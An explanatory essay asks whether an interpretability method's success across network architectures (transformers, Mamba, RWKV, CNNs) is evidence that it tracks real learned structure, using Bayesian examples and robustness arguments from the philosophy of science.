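# Is generality across architectures evidence that an interpretability method tracks real structure?

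## Interpretability methods and the claim that general ones are more trustworthy

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what happens inside trained neural networks. Engineers design a network's training process but not the solution it learns, so nobody can look up why it produces a given output. Researchers have built many methods for finding out, but some have produced convincing results that had little to do with the network under study. Researchers therefore need ways to tell good methods from bad ones.

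One proposed sign of a good interpretability method is that it works on many kinds of network. The reasoning is that a method that merely reflected the quirks of one design should fail on a different design, so a method that keeps working is probably picking up something real. The strength of this inference depends heavily on what "works" and "something real" mean, and both are harder to define than they seem.

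### Networks and their architectures

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. An input (the pixels of a photograph, say, or a sentence chopped into word-like pieces called tokens) enters as a list of numbers, and the network transforms that list in stages called layers. In the simplest case a layer computes

h′ = f(Wh + b)

where h is the incoming list of numbers, f is some simple function such as "replace negative numbers with zero", and W and b hold the layer's weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them over many examples, in whatever direction reduces the network's errors. Once training ends the weights stay the same for every input. The lists h and h′ are the activations, and they change with every input. People usually call a single entry in such a list a neuron or a unit.

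The architecture is the part that training leaves alone: how many layers there are, which numbers feed into which, and what operations combine them.

Convolutional networks (CNNs), the classic design for images, apply the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. A unit in an early layer therefore depends on only a small patch of the image, and a filter that matches a pattern in one corner will match it in any other. Both properties are built into the design rather than learned.

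Transformers, the design behind GPT and most other language models, keep one list of activations per token and use attention to move information between tokens. For each token, an attention head computes how much to draw on each of the other tokens (in GPT, only the earlier ones) and mixes in their information in those proportions. Between the attention steps, ordinary layers process each token's activations separately.

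Recurrent networks read a text one token at a time and keep a fixed-size memory, the state, which they update at each step using the old state and the current token. State-space models such as Mamba are recent relatives of these networks. Their update is roughly hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, where hₜ is the state, xₜ is the current input, and Aₜ and Bₜ depend on xₜ, so the network can keep or drop information based on what it reads. RWKV is another modern recurrent design, built so that training can process a whole text in parallel, as with a transformer. Unlike a transformer, which can directly access every earlier token in its window, Mamba and RWKV can use earlier tokens only through what the state retains. They also have no transformer-style attention heads for researchers to inspect.

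A model family is a set of models that share an architecture and usually a training recipe. Pythia and Gemma are families of transformers, and the Mamba models form a family of their own.

### The methods

An interpretability method is a procedure that takes a network and returns a claim about what the network represents or how it computes. A handful of them come up constantly in arguments about generality:

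- A saliency map marks the pixels of an image that supposedly mattered most for the network's prediction. Many versions work by calculating how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly.
- A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property off the network's activations, for example whether the input sentence is true.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then read the directions as features, meaning the concepts the first network works with.
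- Activation patching copies part of the activations from a run on one input into a run on another input. If the output changes, the copied part probably carries information that matters for it.
- Causal abstraction is a way of backing up the claim that a network implements some simpler algorithm. The researcher intervenes on a variable in the algorithm and on the matching part of the network, and checks that the two interventions have matching effects.
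- A similarity score compares two networks. The researcher feeds both the same inputs and boils down the likeness of their activations to one number.

Much recent work is called mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, uses the term for the study of the mechanisms by which a network generalizes. It contrasts this with an earlier strand of work, including most saliency methods, aimed at explaining why a model made a particular decision.

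In their account, reverse engineering a network takes three steps: dividing it into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. The first step is already a problem because the obvious parts (neurons, attention heads and layers) are poor units to divide it into. Single neurons are often "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Attention heads have the same problem, and some representations may spread across several layers.

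One good reason to want general methods is that the learned algorithm may not line up with neurons, heads and layers, which are parts of the architecture. If it doesn't, a method that reports its findings in terms of those parts may divide the algorithm in the wrong places. A method defined without reference to attention heads at least avoids this mistake with heads.

### Who makes the claim, and how strongly

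A short exchange on LessWrong, an online forum where much AI safety research first appears, contains both a careful statement of the claim and a reason to give it little weight. It began with a note in *StefanHex's Shortform*, a thread of quick remarks by Stefan Heimersheim, a mechanistic interpretability researcher previously at FAR.AI and Apollo Research.

Heimersheim had heard people argue that the field should develop methods that apply to any architecture. Heimersheim agrees that this would be nice to have, and "maybe a sign that a method is principled", but doesn't think it is important in itself. In Heimersheim's view, the hardest step is to understand any AI at all that produces advanced language, at the level of GPT-2 (OpenAI's language model from 2019) or above. Nobody can write an ordinary program that speaks English or explain how GPT-2 does it. The first such model should be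 much harder to understand than the second, and a method that works only on transformers could be enough to understand the first. In a later edit, Heimersheim added that understanding InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier, feels like a significantly smaller achievement, because image models seem so much less capable than language models.

Another forum member agreed and expanded on the remark about methods being principled. This commenter wrote that, at scale, different architectures trained on the same data seem to converge "to some extent" on similar algorithms. The commenter wants to take apart and understand those algorithms, whatever architecture they run on. So if someone can formulate a method in a mostly architecture-independent way, the commenter takes that as a "weakly promising sign" that the method finds the structure of the learned algorithm rather than of its implementation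 on one architecture.

This claim is modest, but it rests on the empirical premise that the architectures converge on the same algorithm. If a transformer and a Mamba model solved the same task by quite different algorithms, an architecture-independent method would have no common algorithm to find. The claim is also about how a method is formulated, which one can judge from its definition before running it. The more popular argument, that a method which picked up quirks of one architecture would fail on others, is about what happens when people run it. A method can supply either kind of evidence without the other.

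Other replies in the thread had little to do with evidence. One commenter thought that people usually ask for architecture-independent methods because they doubt that large language models are the road to artificial general intelligence. If they are right, work tied closely to language models will yield a weaker understanding than hoped, and it would be better to discuss directly how well each kind of work transfers. Another said that the safety benefits might require only one interpretable model at each level of capability. On this view, people don't need to interpret GPT-4 itself if they can interpret some other model that is as capable and make a good enough case for using that one.

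Both replies are about whether a method will still be useful when the technology changes. That is a good thing to want, but it is separate from whether the method's findings are true. A method could be right about transformers but useless on whatever replaces them, and one that runs on every network could still be wrong about all of them.

Sharkey and colleagues mostly value generality as insurance against changes in architecture. They note that future frontier models may use different architectures from today's, and suggest that researchers may need to study a wider range of models and look for universal approaches. (Heimersheim is one of the 29 authors, but there is no contradiction here, since the review is a synthesis and expressly doesn't speak for each of them.) They also report that, as of 2025, the vast majority of mechanistic interpretability research had focused on three model families,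 namely convolutional image models, text models based on BERT, and text models based on GPT. BERT and GPT are both transformers, so the three families cover only two architectures, one of which is represented only by image models. The review adds that because so much of the work is on transformers, it doesn't separate observations that are specific to transformers from those that are not.

Arguments from generality therefore rest on little evidence. A method reported to "work across models" may have been tested only on several sizes of GPT, which share essentially the same architecture.

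Methods can also generalise across model sizes, and Heimersheim has defended a version of this claim. Someone asked how a researcher could know that a method that worked on GPT-2 through GPT-5 would keep working on the next model, particularly if that model used alien concepts. Heimersheim's answer covered only unsupervised methods, which take no human concepts as input and rest on mathematical assumptions about the network. An SAE assumes that sparse combinations of features are the best way to compress the activations. Another such assumption is that a network's output is more sensitive to the directions it computes with than to neighbouring directions. Heimersheim sees no reason why an assumption that held for four generations of models should happen to fail just when the concepts become alien. Heimersheim excludes methods that rely on human concepts, which will probably break exactly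 when the network develops non-human ones, and methods that suffer from complexity, such as analysing a full circuit, which should get gradually worse as models grow.

The inference from past success to future success seems sound, but it depends on the assumption that the method was succeeding at the right thing on GPT-2.

### Three senses of generality

The word "general" covers at least three different facts about a method.

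The weakest form of generality is general applicability, which means that a researcher can run the method on many architectures. Probes have this property because they need only activations and labels, and every neural network has activations. A method that shows which earlier tokens an attention head draws on lacks it, because Mamba, for example, has no attention heads. Probes use a network's internal activations and still run on any architecture, so some writers define "model-agnostic" too narrowly when they reserve it for black-box methods, which use only inputs and outputs.

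Applicability says very little about truth. It is a fact about what the method takes as input.

General success is stronger. It means that the method scores well, in many architectures, on whatever test its users normally apply. SAEs are usually tested on how closely they reconstruct the original activations, so an SAE method would show general success if it did this well in a GPT-style transformer, in Mamba and in RWKV. How impressive that would be depends on how hard the test is. Heimersheim (StefanHex) checked this by comparing SAEs with K-means clustering, a much cruder technique that sorts the activations into groups and replaces each one with the centre of its group. Clustering explained 72 to 87 percent of the variance in the activations, about as much as ordinary SAEs but less than the better ones. Heimersheim called the result neutral on SAEs, which seems right. A good reconstruction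 score is what one would expect if the activations were sums of a few features, but one would see roughly the same score if they simply came in clumps. Getting that score in five more architectures wouldn't settle which explanation is correct.

A demanding test can also show that a method has only partly succeeded. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* (2024) reported that when the company replaced GPT-4's activations with its sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, performance fell to that of a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no good way to check whether its interpretations of the features were valid, which accurate reconstruction alone would not establish.

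The third sense is general agreement, where the method produces the same finding in many architectures. For example, a researcher might train SAEs on a transformer and on a Mamba model and find in each dictionary a direction that is active on French text and little else. Sharkey and colleagues make a similar distinction, treating whether methods transfer and whether conclusions transfer as two separate open questions. They connect the second to the universality hypothesis, the idea that different networks learn similar features and circuits (a circuit is a group of connected components that do some job together).

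When people hear that an interpretability method is general, they tend to imagine that it returns the same findings on different architectures. This sense of generality bears most directly on the commenter's idea of a shared learned algorithm, but whether the findings agree depends on the networks as well as the method. A small transformer trained on modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, as on a clock face) learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms, whereas a person would just add and carry. If another architecture learned to do the sum differently, an accurate method should return different findings for the two.

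Agreement across architectures also does not guarantee that a method tracks real structure. A method can give consistent results because it barely responds to the network, just as a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives the same reading in every room. Some saliency methods produce what looks like an outline of the photograph almost regardless of the network.

### Real structure and artifacts

In this debate, real structure means structure that the network both acquired in training and uses to produce its outputs.

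The first half excludes whatever the architecture already supplies. Zach Furman compares a network to an FPGA, a chip with a generic grid of logic components that an engineer configures into a specific circuit. The architecture is the grid and the learned weights are the configuration. A network has parts that feed into other parts because its designers built it that way. The interesting claim is that training discovers an "effective program" within the grid. Furman places this program between the weights and the function that maps inputs to outputs. Similarly, an FPGA's configuration specifies a circuit, and the circuit computes a function. Two different circuits can compute the same function, so someone who sees only the inputs and outputs can't tell which circuit is inside.

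The second half, about use, excludes information that is present in the activations but that the model doesn't use. A probe may predict a property from a layer's activations with high accuracy even though no later layer uses that information. Sharkey and colleagues criticize probes in general for detecting correlations in the activations rather than causal variables.

Under this definition, real structure doesn't have to be sensible. The same review mentions image models that recognize elephants by the texture of their hide rather than their shape, and others that identify fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. The fingers are in the pictures only because of how people photograph fish. But the network learned to rely on them, so a method that highlights them has found real structure, and that is useful to the person using it.

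An artifact is a reported finding that comes from somewhere other than what the network learned. There are four places it can come from.

The first is the input data that the researcher feeds into the network while studying it. (The fish photographs, by contrast, shaped the weights during training.) In a thought experiment from StefanHex, a language model's training data contains no Wikipedia, but a researcher trains an SAE on the model's activations using text that does. The SAE will probably learn Wikipedia features, such as one for the site's citation syntax, even though the concept was absent from the model's training data and the model has no representation dedicated to it. The feature is in the dictionary because it helped to compress the researcher's text.

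A second example from Heimersheim shows why this matters. Suppose an SAE trained on a model playing the board games Civilization and Risk finds a feature for strategic deception. The model may be using a broader concept, such as power dynamics, and the deceptive moves in those two games just happened to lie along one direction. Someone who monitors that direction will miss deception that arises from the same concept in other settings.

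Heimersheim's preferred remedy is to rely on data as little as possible. One way is to nudge the activations in various directions and see whether the model responds differently to some of them. In early work by Heimersheim's mentee Francisco, language models responded somewhat differently to directions that other methods had already found, including SAE directions, than to random ones. The measure was an exponent p fitted to the model's responses, where p = 2 means that a direction has no special status. The suspected features had a p of about 2.3. Heimersheim acknowledges that the measure is weak, because a brute-force search for directions with a high p turns up pathological ones.

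The untrained architecture is another source of apparent structure. A convolutional network with random weights already processes nearby pixels together because its filters are small. If a study of a trained CNN concluded that the network "has learned to process images locally", it would be attributing to training a property that the designers built in. More elaborate findings can have the same origin, and several well-regarded methods find apparent structure in untrained networks.

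The mathematics of a method can also produce a misleading result. StefanHex points to a two-dimensional example from *The Geometry of Truth*, which concerns probes that separate true statements from false ones. In the example, true and false statements differ along the direction (1, 0), and an unrelated property, equally common in both groups, spreads all the activations out along (1, 1). A probe trained by logistic regression, the standard technique, separates the groups most cleanly by reading along (1, −1), where the unrelated property cancels out. The probe is an excellent classifier, but it points 45 degrees away from the direction in which truth is encoded. A researcher who took the probe's direction to be the network's own "truth direction" would be wrong, entirely because of the mathematics of the probe. Subtracting the average false activation from the average true one gives (1,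 0), the right answer in this setup.

That example doesn't depend on the architecture. Provided the activations had that shape, the probe would score very well in a transformer, in Mamba or in a convolutional network, and the conclusion drawn from it would still be false.

The last source is the analyst, who chooses the examples, the metric and the words. The K-means comparison had a mishap of this kind on its way to the figures above. There are two formulas in circulation for the fraction of variance that a reconstruction leaves unexplained. Write x for an activation, x̂ for its reconstruction and μ for the average activation:

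A = (sum of ‖x − x̂‖² over all samples) ÷ (sum of ‖x − μ‖² over all samples)

B = average over all samples of (‖x − x̂‖² ÷ ‖x − μ‖²)

Formula B gives more weight to samples close to the average. Heimersheim had calculated the clustering results with A but taken the SAE results from a benchmark that used B. The comparison made no sense until other forum members helped trace the problem to this mismatch, rather than to any network or interpretability method.

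A misleading label can be harder to notice than a misleading formula. Researchers long described one neuron in an image model as responding to two unrelated things, cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a recent essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that such neurons respond to one thing after all, such as a V shape. Heimersheim considers this a valuable contribution but doubts that single neurons will be enough for understanding language models. A commenter on the thread questioned whether the distinction between one thing and two is real, since it seems to depend partly on the observer's vocabulary. People have a word for V shapes but none for things that look like both a cat's face and the front of a car. If they had already grouped those things together, they would have said from the start that the neuron responds to one thing.

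### The same finding can be an artifact for one claim and not for another

A finding is an artifact only relative to a claim that someone bases on it, so findings don't divide simply into real ones and artifacts, even though the four sources might suggest that they do.

Suppose a researcher shows thousands of images to a convolutional network trained to tell dog breeds apart. The researcher finds that one unit in the first layer responds strongly to diagonal edges and hardly at all to anything else.

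The claim "this unit detects diagonal edges" is true. A researcher can confirm it from the weights, which form a light band beside a dark one, and can switch the unit off to see whether the predictions change.

A mild preference for diagonal edges isn't enough to show that training made a filter an edge detector. Random filters are nearly always lopsided, and almost any lopsided filter responds a bit more to edges at one angle than at another, so the untrained architecture would account for that preference. A clean pair of bands in the filter is stronger evidence, since random weights almost never look like that.

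Finding an edge detector in a network trained to tell dog breeds apart doesn't show that the network developed it for that purpose. Networks trained to recognize cars or furniture have much the same units in their first layers. An algorithm that only looks for an economical code for patches of natural photographs, without labels or a recognition task, produces them too. Photographs are full of edges, which is enough to explain the unit. The edge detector is real, learned and in use, but as evidence about dog breeds it is an artifact of the input data.

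Saliency maps raise the same problem in a more practical form. A map that traces a beagle's ears and muzzle might accurately show where the photograph has edges but give no information about why the network classified it as a beagle.

The value of a wider search depends on the claim in the same way. Finding edge detectors in ten architectures is the right kind of evidence for the claim that image networks in general detect edges early on. But if the theory is about dog breeds, the tenth architecture adds nothing to the first, because all ten learned from photographs. This is an example of a shared artifact, a misleading finding whose cause is present in every architecture tested.

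## How much support agreement across architectures can give

The inference from generality to trustworthiness rests on three premises:

1. A method that tracks real structure would probably pass on other architectures.
2. A method that returns artifacts would probably not pass on them.
3. The architectures are independent tests, so an artifact that gets past one of them has no better chance of getting past the next.

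A method can "pass" across architectures by getting a good score on each (general success) or by producing matching findings (general agreement). A good score is usually easier to get by accident than a matching finding.

Experimental evidence on each premise comes from attempts to carry findings over from transformers to other architectures and from tests on randomized or untrained networks. Before looking at that evidence, we can calculate how much support agreement would give if all three premises held, and how quickly that support disappears if one of them is slightly wrong.

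### A worked example

Call a method sound if it tracks real structure and unsound if it returns artifacts. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a run of passes should raise someone's confidence that a method is sound. It is simplest in terms of odds (a probability of 0.3 means odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43):

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the method is sound, divided by its probability if the method is unsound.

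The numbers in this example are invented, since nobody has counted how often sound and unsound methods pass. Suppose a method has a 0.3 prior probability of being sound, and that on any given architecture a sound method passes with probability 0.8 and an unsound one with probability 0.2. If the tests are independent, a sound method passes on three architectures with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and an unsound one with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. The likelihood ratio is 64, so three passes raise the probability that the method is sound from 0.3 to 0.96.

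That is a large gain from three experiments, and it doesn't require sound methods to pass often. For a run of passes, only the ratio of the two pass rates matters. If sound methods passed 40 percent of the time and unsound ones 10 percent, three passes would still give a ratio of 64 to 1 in favor of soundness. So a defender of the argument can admit that sound methods often fail to transfer, provided that unsound ones transfer much less often.

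The independence premise is far more fragile. Suppose that with probability s an unsound method's artifact is a shared one, so the method passes everywhere. Otherwise it passes 20 percent of the time, as before. Then

P(n passes in a row, if unsound) = s + (1 − s) × 0.2ⁿ

With s = 0.1, the probability that an unsound method passes all three times is 0.107 instead of 0.008. The likelihood ratio drops from 64 to 4.8, and the probability of soundness after three passes is 0.67. With s = 0.5, the ratio is 1.02, and three passes leave the probability of soundness at its starting value of 0.30.

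The probability that the method is sound, after an unbroken run of passes, looks like this:

| Passes in a row | s = 0 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

In the middle column, confidence peaks at three passes and then falls. In the last column, it starts falling with the second pass, and by the fifth the likelihood ratio is 0.66, so five straight passes count against the method. This happens because a sound method in this example fails one time in five, which gives it only about a one in three chance of passing all five times, while a shared artifact passes every time.

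This result assumes that a sound method has an independent chance of failing on each architecture, an assumption one could reasonably reject. Perhaps sound methods instead divide into those that work everywhere (say, 80 percent) and those that work only on the architectures they were developed for. In that case a long streak would never count against a method at these values of s. But the support it gives would still have a ceiling, because once the artifacts that passed by luck have failed, the likelihood ratio is the share of sound methods that pass everywhere divided by the share of unsound methods that do. For s = 0.1 the ceiling is 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.77.

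A method's unbroken success across architectures is a concern only if a sound method should sometimes fail or change its answer. When success means returning the same finding, there is often good reason to expect some variation in a sound method's answers, since networks with different designs may compute things differently.

A method that fails on one architecture can be more likely to be sound than one that passes on all of them. Take s = 0.5 again and suppose the method passes on four architectures and fails on a fifth. The probability that it is sound is 0.98, against 0.22 for five passes, because a shared artifact would have passed all five. The 0.98 is unrealistically high because the calculation assumes that shared artifacts appear in every architecture. If they appeared in 95 percent of architectures, four passes and a failure would give 0.63, still much higher than the 0.27 for five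 passes. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023) make a similar point about scientific modelling, where finding that a result is fragile can be as valuable as finding that it is robust, or more so.

### Independent lies

Robustness analysis means checking whether a result still holds when the method or model changes. Much of the debate about it goes back to Levins (1966), *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. Levins argued that a faithful model of an ecosystem might need a hundred simultaneous equations that nobody could solve, with hundreds of parameters that nobody could measure. Biologists therefore had to simplify, and then could not easily tell whether a result came from the biology or from the simplifications.

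Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that make different simplifications but share a common biological assumption. If the models all give similar results, they yield what he called a "robust theorem", which depends relatively little on the details of any one model.

One of Levins's theorems holds that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning they tolerate a wide range of conditions. One model allowed only a few distinct types of environment, while a second allowed a continuous range. Both gave this result, but their agreement might have come from the approach they shared, which was to calculate which population would do best and ignore genetics. Levins therefore built a third model with an explicit, if very simple, genetic system, and it gave the same result.

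Levins's choice of a third model is a good guide to choosing a third architecture. A researcher whose method has worked on two sizes of GPT should ask what those models have in common apart from the structure the method supposedly tracks. Both use attention, for example, which is a reason to try Mamba next rather than a third size of GPT.

Levins also gave an example of two models whose agreement was very weak evidence because they shared an artifact. In the standard equation for population growth, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, x is the size of the population, K is the number that the environment can support, and r is the rate at which the population grows when it is small. The equation implies that a high r leads to a smaller average population. A quite different model, with many predators and prey and no K, implies the same. Levins traced both results to an unintended side effect of the mathematics,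 in which a high r also makes populations crash faster when they are too large. Adding a term −px to the first equation, for animals lost to outside predators, can reverse the result, since the population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which increases with r.

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, gave the general argument for the practice. If each of m ways of reaching a conclusion goes wrong with probability p, and they go wrong independently, they all go wrong together with probability pᵐ. This is the 0.2³ of the worked example. A chain of reasoning behaves in the opposite way, because every added step is another chance of error. Twenty steps that are each 95 percent reliable all hold only 36 percent of the time. (The argument from generality is itself a short chain. If each of its three premises had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, all three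 would hold about half the time.)

Wimsatt also warned that the formula produces illusions when people wrongly assume independence. His example was group selection, the idea that natural selection can act on whole groups as well as on individuals. Almost all of the twelve available mathematical models predicted that group selection would matter only in rare circumstances. Michael Wade then tested the idea on laboratory populations of flour beetles and found that group selection could overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction.

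Wade re-examined the models and found that most of their assumptions differed but five were widely shared. Every model made at least three of these, and five models made all five. All five were unrealistic, and each made group selection look weaker than it is. One, for example, was that groups could differ in how long they survived but not in how quickly they produced new groups, although differences in reproduction affect selection much more.

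Some of the biologists who built these models were sympathetic to group selection, so bias towards the conclusion can't explain the pattern. Wimsatt attributed it to their shared habit of treating a group as a mere collection of individuals, which made the shared assumptions look harmless.

Interpretability researchers could easily end up in the same position. Teams working on different architectures may use the same text, the same metrics and the same idea of what a feature should look like. If twelve teams report the same finding in twelve architectures, the number of independent tests could be much closer to one than to twelve. Wimsatt points out that rules of thumb make systematic errors, so someone who understands how a rule works can construct cases where it will fail. By the same logic, a good next network to test is one built so that the method will fail if it relies on a suspected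 shortcut.

### The objection and the replies

Levins's best-known critics, Orzack and Sober, responded to him in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993). Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, recounts their main point about independence, which is that Levins's own procedure prevents the models from being independent. The models have to share a biological assumption. If that assumption drives the result, then getting the result from one model makes it more likely that the next will give it too. The models also can't be logically independent of each other. For example, one may assume that animals mate at random and another that like mates with like, and both assumptions can't be true.

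According to Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2006), they also objected more broadly that the practice is a nonempirical form of confirmation that works only under unusual circumstances. Models are pieces of mathematics, so a biologist who compares several of them has not made any observations of animals.

This broader charge doesn't apply to interpretability. When a researcher runs a method on a trained Mamba model, the result is an observation of the model being studied, and nobody knows in advance what it will be. The point about independence still applies, because architectures in a comparison usually share a task and training data. This makes it plausible that they learned the same structure, but it could also produce the same artifact in all of them.

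Levins replied in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993) that the critics had treated a process of building models as a static collection of models. Levins repeated the claim that several models make an inference more reliable, and said that in 1966 it had seemed too obvious to need an argument. This does little to establish how much more reliable the inference becomes, or when.

Weisberg replied with a new account of what robustness analysis does. A later example from Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman, the Volterra principle, shows the kind of conclusion it can support. The principle concerns a prey species and its predator, such as a pest and the insects that eat it. A poison that kills both will, other things being equal, leave more of the pest and fewer of its predators. Many different models give this result, which is good evidence that if two species are linked in this way and nothing else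 interferes, the poison will have this effect. Finding out whether the insects in a particular field are linked in this way requires observing them.

Generality across architectures can support a conditional claim, such as "if a network has learned sparse features, this method will find them". Whether a particular network has learned sparse features is a separate question. To support the conditional claim, researchers should next test the method on a network they already know has sparse features, whatever its architecture.

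More recently, Harris argued in *Epistemic value of independent lies* that the independence condition in one prominent defence of robustness is not credible. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* concedes this but replies that agreement can raise confidence in a result without full independence, although high confidence requires showing that every false assumption is independent. Similarly, in the worked example, three passes raise the probability from 0.3 to 0.67 when there is a one in ten chance of a shared artifact, but further passes never raise it to 0.9.

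### Changing the microscope or changing the specimen

The most persuasive example of agreement as evidence comes from biology. *Microscopes* (Hacking, 1983) describes small dots, called dense bodies, that appear in blood platelets under a low-powered electron microscope. They might have been important to how blood works, or they might have been artifacts of the microscope.

To test whether the dots were artifacts, researchers fixed slices of platelets to a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, photographed them with an electron microscope, and then looked at the same squares with a fluorescence microscope. The dots were in the same places. An electron microscope passes electrons through the specimen, while a fluorescence microscope makes stained parts of it glow, and these processes have almost nothing in common. Hacking thought it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both repeatedly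 produced the same arrangement of dots with nothing there. His mentor, Richard Skaer, had expected to show that the dots were artifacts, but gave up the idea within five minutes of examining the finished images.

Generality across architectures differs from Skaer's argument in an important way. Skaer looked at the same specimen, down to the lettered square, with different instruments. A researcher who trains sparse autoencoders on a transformer, then on Mamba, then on RWKV is using the same instrument on different specimens. A flaw in a microscope would show up on platelets, pollen and pond water alike. Hacking mentions that as late as the 1860s microscopists were still debating whether the globules they saw were part of living material or came from the instrument. The globules came from the instrument, and looking at more kinds of tissue through it would not have settled the debate.

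Changing the architecture directly changes only one of the four sources of artifacts, the quirks of a particular design. It is therefore a good way to test for those quirks, but a poor way to test for artifacts from the other three sources.

The closer parallel to Skaer's experiment would be to use several methods on one network and check whether they pick out the same thing. The methods would have to be as unrelated as the two microscopes. A probe and an SAE are not a very good pair, since both usually look for directions in the same activations, recorded on the same text. A probe and an intervention that changes the network's behavior are a better pair.

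Hacking's second argument is about the grid itself. Manufacturers draw the grid at a large size, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result. Under a microscope, the finished disc shows the letters that were drawn. We know the microscope shows this structure correctly because people made the disc to have it. The equivalent in interpretability is a network with weights set by hand to carry out a known algorithm. If a method can't recover that algorithm, its success on five commercial language models shouldn't reassure anyone. Such a network is probably a better next test than another unexplained one, although it may be much tidier than a trained network and so an easier case.

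Hacking thought agreement between instruments was one of several reasons to believe in what microscopes show, though not a conclusive one. Biologists also inject fluid into part of a cell and watch what happens, and they check what they see against biochemistry.

### Choosing a test that rules something out

Independence is hard to achieve, but Schupbach argues that agreement can still give strong support, as it has in the history of science. He also argues that a set of tests is diverse because of something other than independence.

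The main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. The grains were unusually large and cylindrical, so he first wondered whether their shape was responsible, but pollen from other plants jiggled too. To test whether the motion came from a sexual drive in pollen or a vital force in living matter, he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they also moved. Other experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. In the early twentieth century Albert Einstein explained the motion as the effect of invisible molecules in the liquid, and the physicist Jean Perrin argued that the accumulated experiments left no other plausible source.

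The pollen and powdered rock experiments shared the water, the lighting and the way the particles were suspended, so they were not independent in any useful sense. If the water had made one experiment misleading, it probably would have made the other misleading too. Yet the step from pollen to rock was very informative, because it ruled out the vital force.

On Schupbach's account, a new test adds something when the favored explanation makes success very likely and a rival that earlier tests hadn't ruled out makes failure very likely. Other differences between the new test and earlier ones don't matter. The premise that the architectures are independent can then be replaced with a weaker one, that each new architecture lacks something a remaining rival explanation depends on.

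Schupbach also works out how much such a test is worth. In the simplest case the two explanations exclude each other, the favored one makes success nearly certain, and the rival makes it nearly impossible. If the rival had probability q just before the test, a success multiplies the probability of the favored explanation by at least about

1 / (1 − q)

Ruling out a rival explanation that had a probability of 0.02 multiplies the favored explanation's probability by only 1.02, while ruling out one that had a probability of 0.69 multiplies it by more than three.

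In the worked example, with s = 0.5 and three passes, the method is sound with probability 0.30, and the shared artifact has probability 0.69. If the method also passes on a fourth architecture of the usual kind, where the shared artifact would pass too, the probability of soundness falls to 0.26. Suppose the researcher instead finds a test that removes the artifact's cause, so that the artifact would pass only 5 percent of the time, while a sound method still passes 80 percent of the time. A single pass on that test raises the probability of soundness from 0.30 to 0.87.

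Two explanations can also compete when both might be true. A sparse autoencoder might find a direction for French partly because the network has learned one and partly because the researcher's text contains a lot of French. But if the text is enough to explain why the autoencoder found the direction, finding it is no longer a reason to believe that the network learned the feature. Schupbach shows that a discriminating test typically helps in this case too, by restoring the support that the favored explanation had lost to its rival.

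Suppose a researcher finds the direction for French in a GPT-style transformer, in Mamba and in RWKV. The Mamba result rules out the suspicion that the direction is a side effect of attention, because Mamba has no transformer-style attention. RWKV has none either, so its result adds nothing on that point. None of the three results weakens the suspicion that the direction is an artifact of the researcher's text. To test that, the researcher could remove the direction from the activations and see whether the network gets worse at French in particular. French words may also differ so much from English ones that even an untrained network would keep them apart, which the researcher could test by using the same network with random weights. The researcher can run both tests without a new architecture.

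Testing another architecture is the right choice when the rival explanation depends on a design feature that all the earlier networks shared. Transformers, Mamba and RWKV, for instance, all carry information forward in a running total to which each layer adds its output. A by-product of this running total would appear in all three, so the next test should use a network without one, even if that network is old or performs badly.

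Brownian motion stayed the same under some changes but varied with the size of the particles and the temperature of the liquid. A theory about molecules in the liquid can explain both what stayed the same and what varied. Likewise, an interpretability finding would be more convincing if its supporters could predict which networks should lack it.

### Severity

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo asks instead whether the test would have caught the error if there had been one. In *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML*, Mayo (2025) states that a claim lacks warrant if little or nothing has been done to find its flaws. A claim passes a severe test if it survives a procedure that probably would have exposed any flaws.

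To meet Mayo's severity requirement, a claim based on generality mostly needs evidence that artifacts would fail the test. A method that passes on ten architectures has not been severely tested if almost any method passes its usual test. A researcher can check this by running the method on null models, where there is nothing to find, and counting how often it reports something anyway. By Mayo's standard, a network with random weights may therefore be a better next test than any trained one.

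Mayo also worries about searching, and gives the example of a company that must explain a computer's decision to the person it affects. If the company can search through enough of the person's characteristics, it will find some that correlate with the decision. The explanation will look well supported, but the company would have found one that looked just as good whatever the real reason was.

A researcher can do something similar with architectures without intending to deceive. In the version of the worked example without shared artifacts, an unsound method has a 0.8 percent chance of passing on three architectures chosen in advance. If the researcher tries ten architectures and reports only the successes, the method has a 32 percent chance of passing on at least three. A reader who assumes the three reported architectures were chosen in advance will compute a likelihood ratio of 64. Comparing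 how likely a sound and an unsound method are to produce such a report gives a ratio of about 3.

Mayo regards this as a basic weakness of the Bayesian approach, which measures evidence by the likelihood ratio of the observed data and so has no direct grounds for objecting to how someone searched for them. A Bayesian can reply that the search is part of the data, as the second calculation assumes. Readers of an interpretability paper face the same practical problem on both views, because they can't do either calculation unless the researcher reports the failures.

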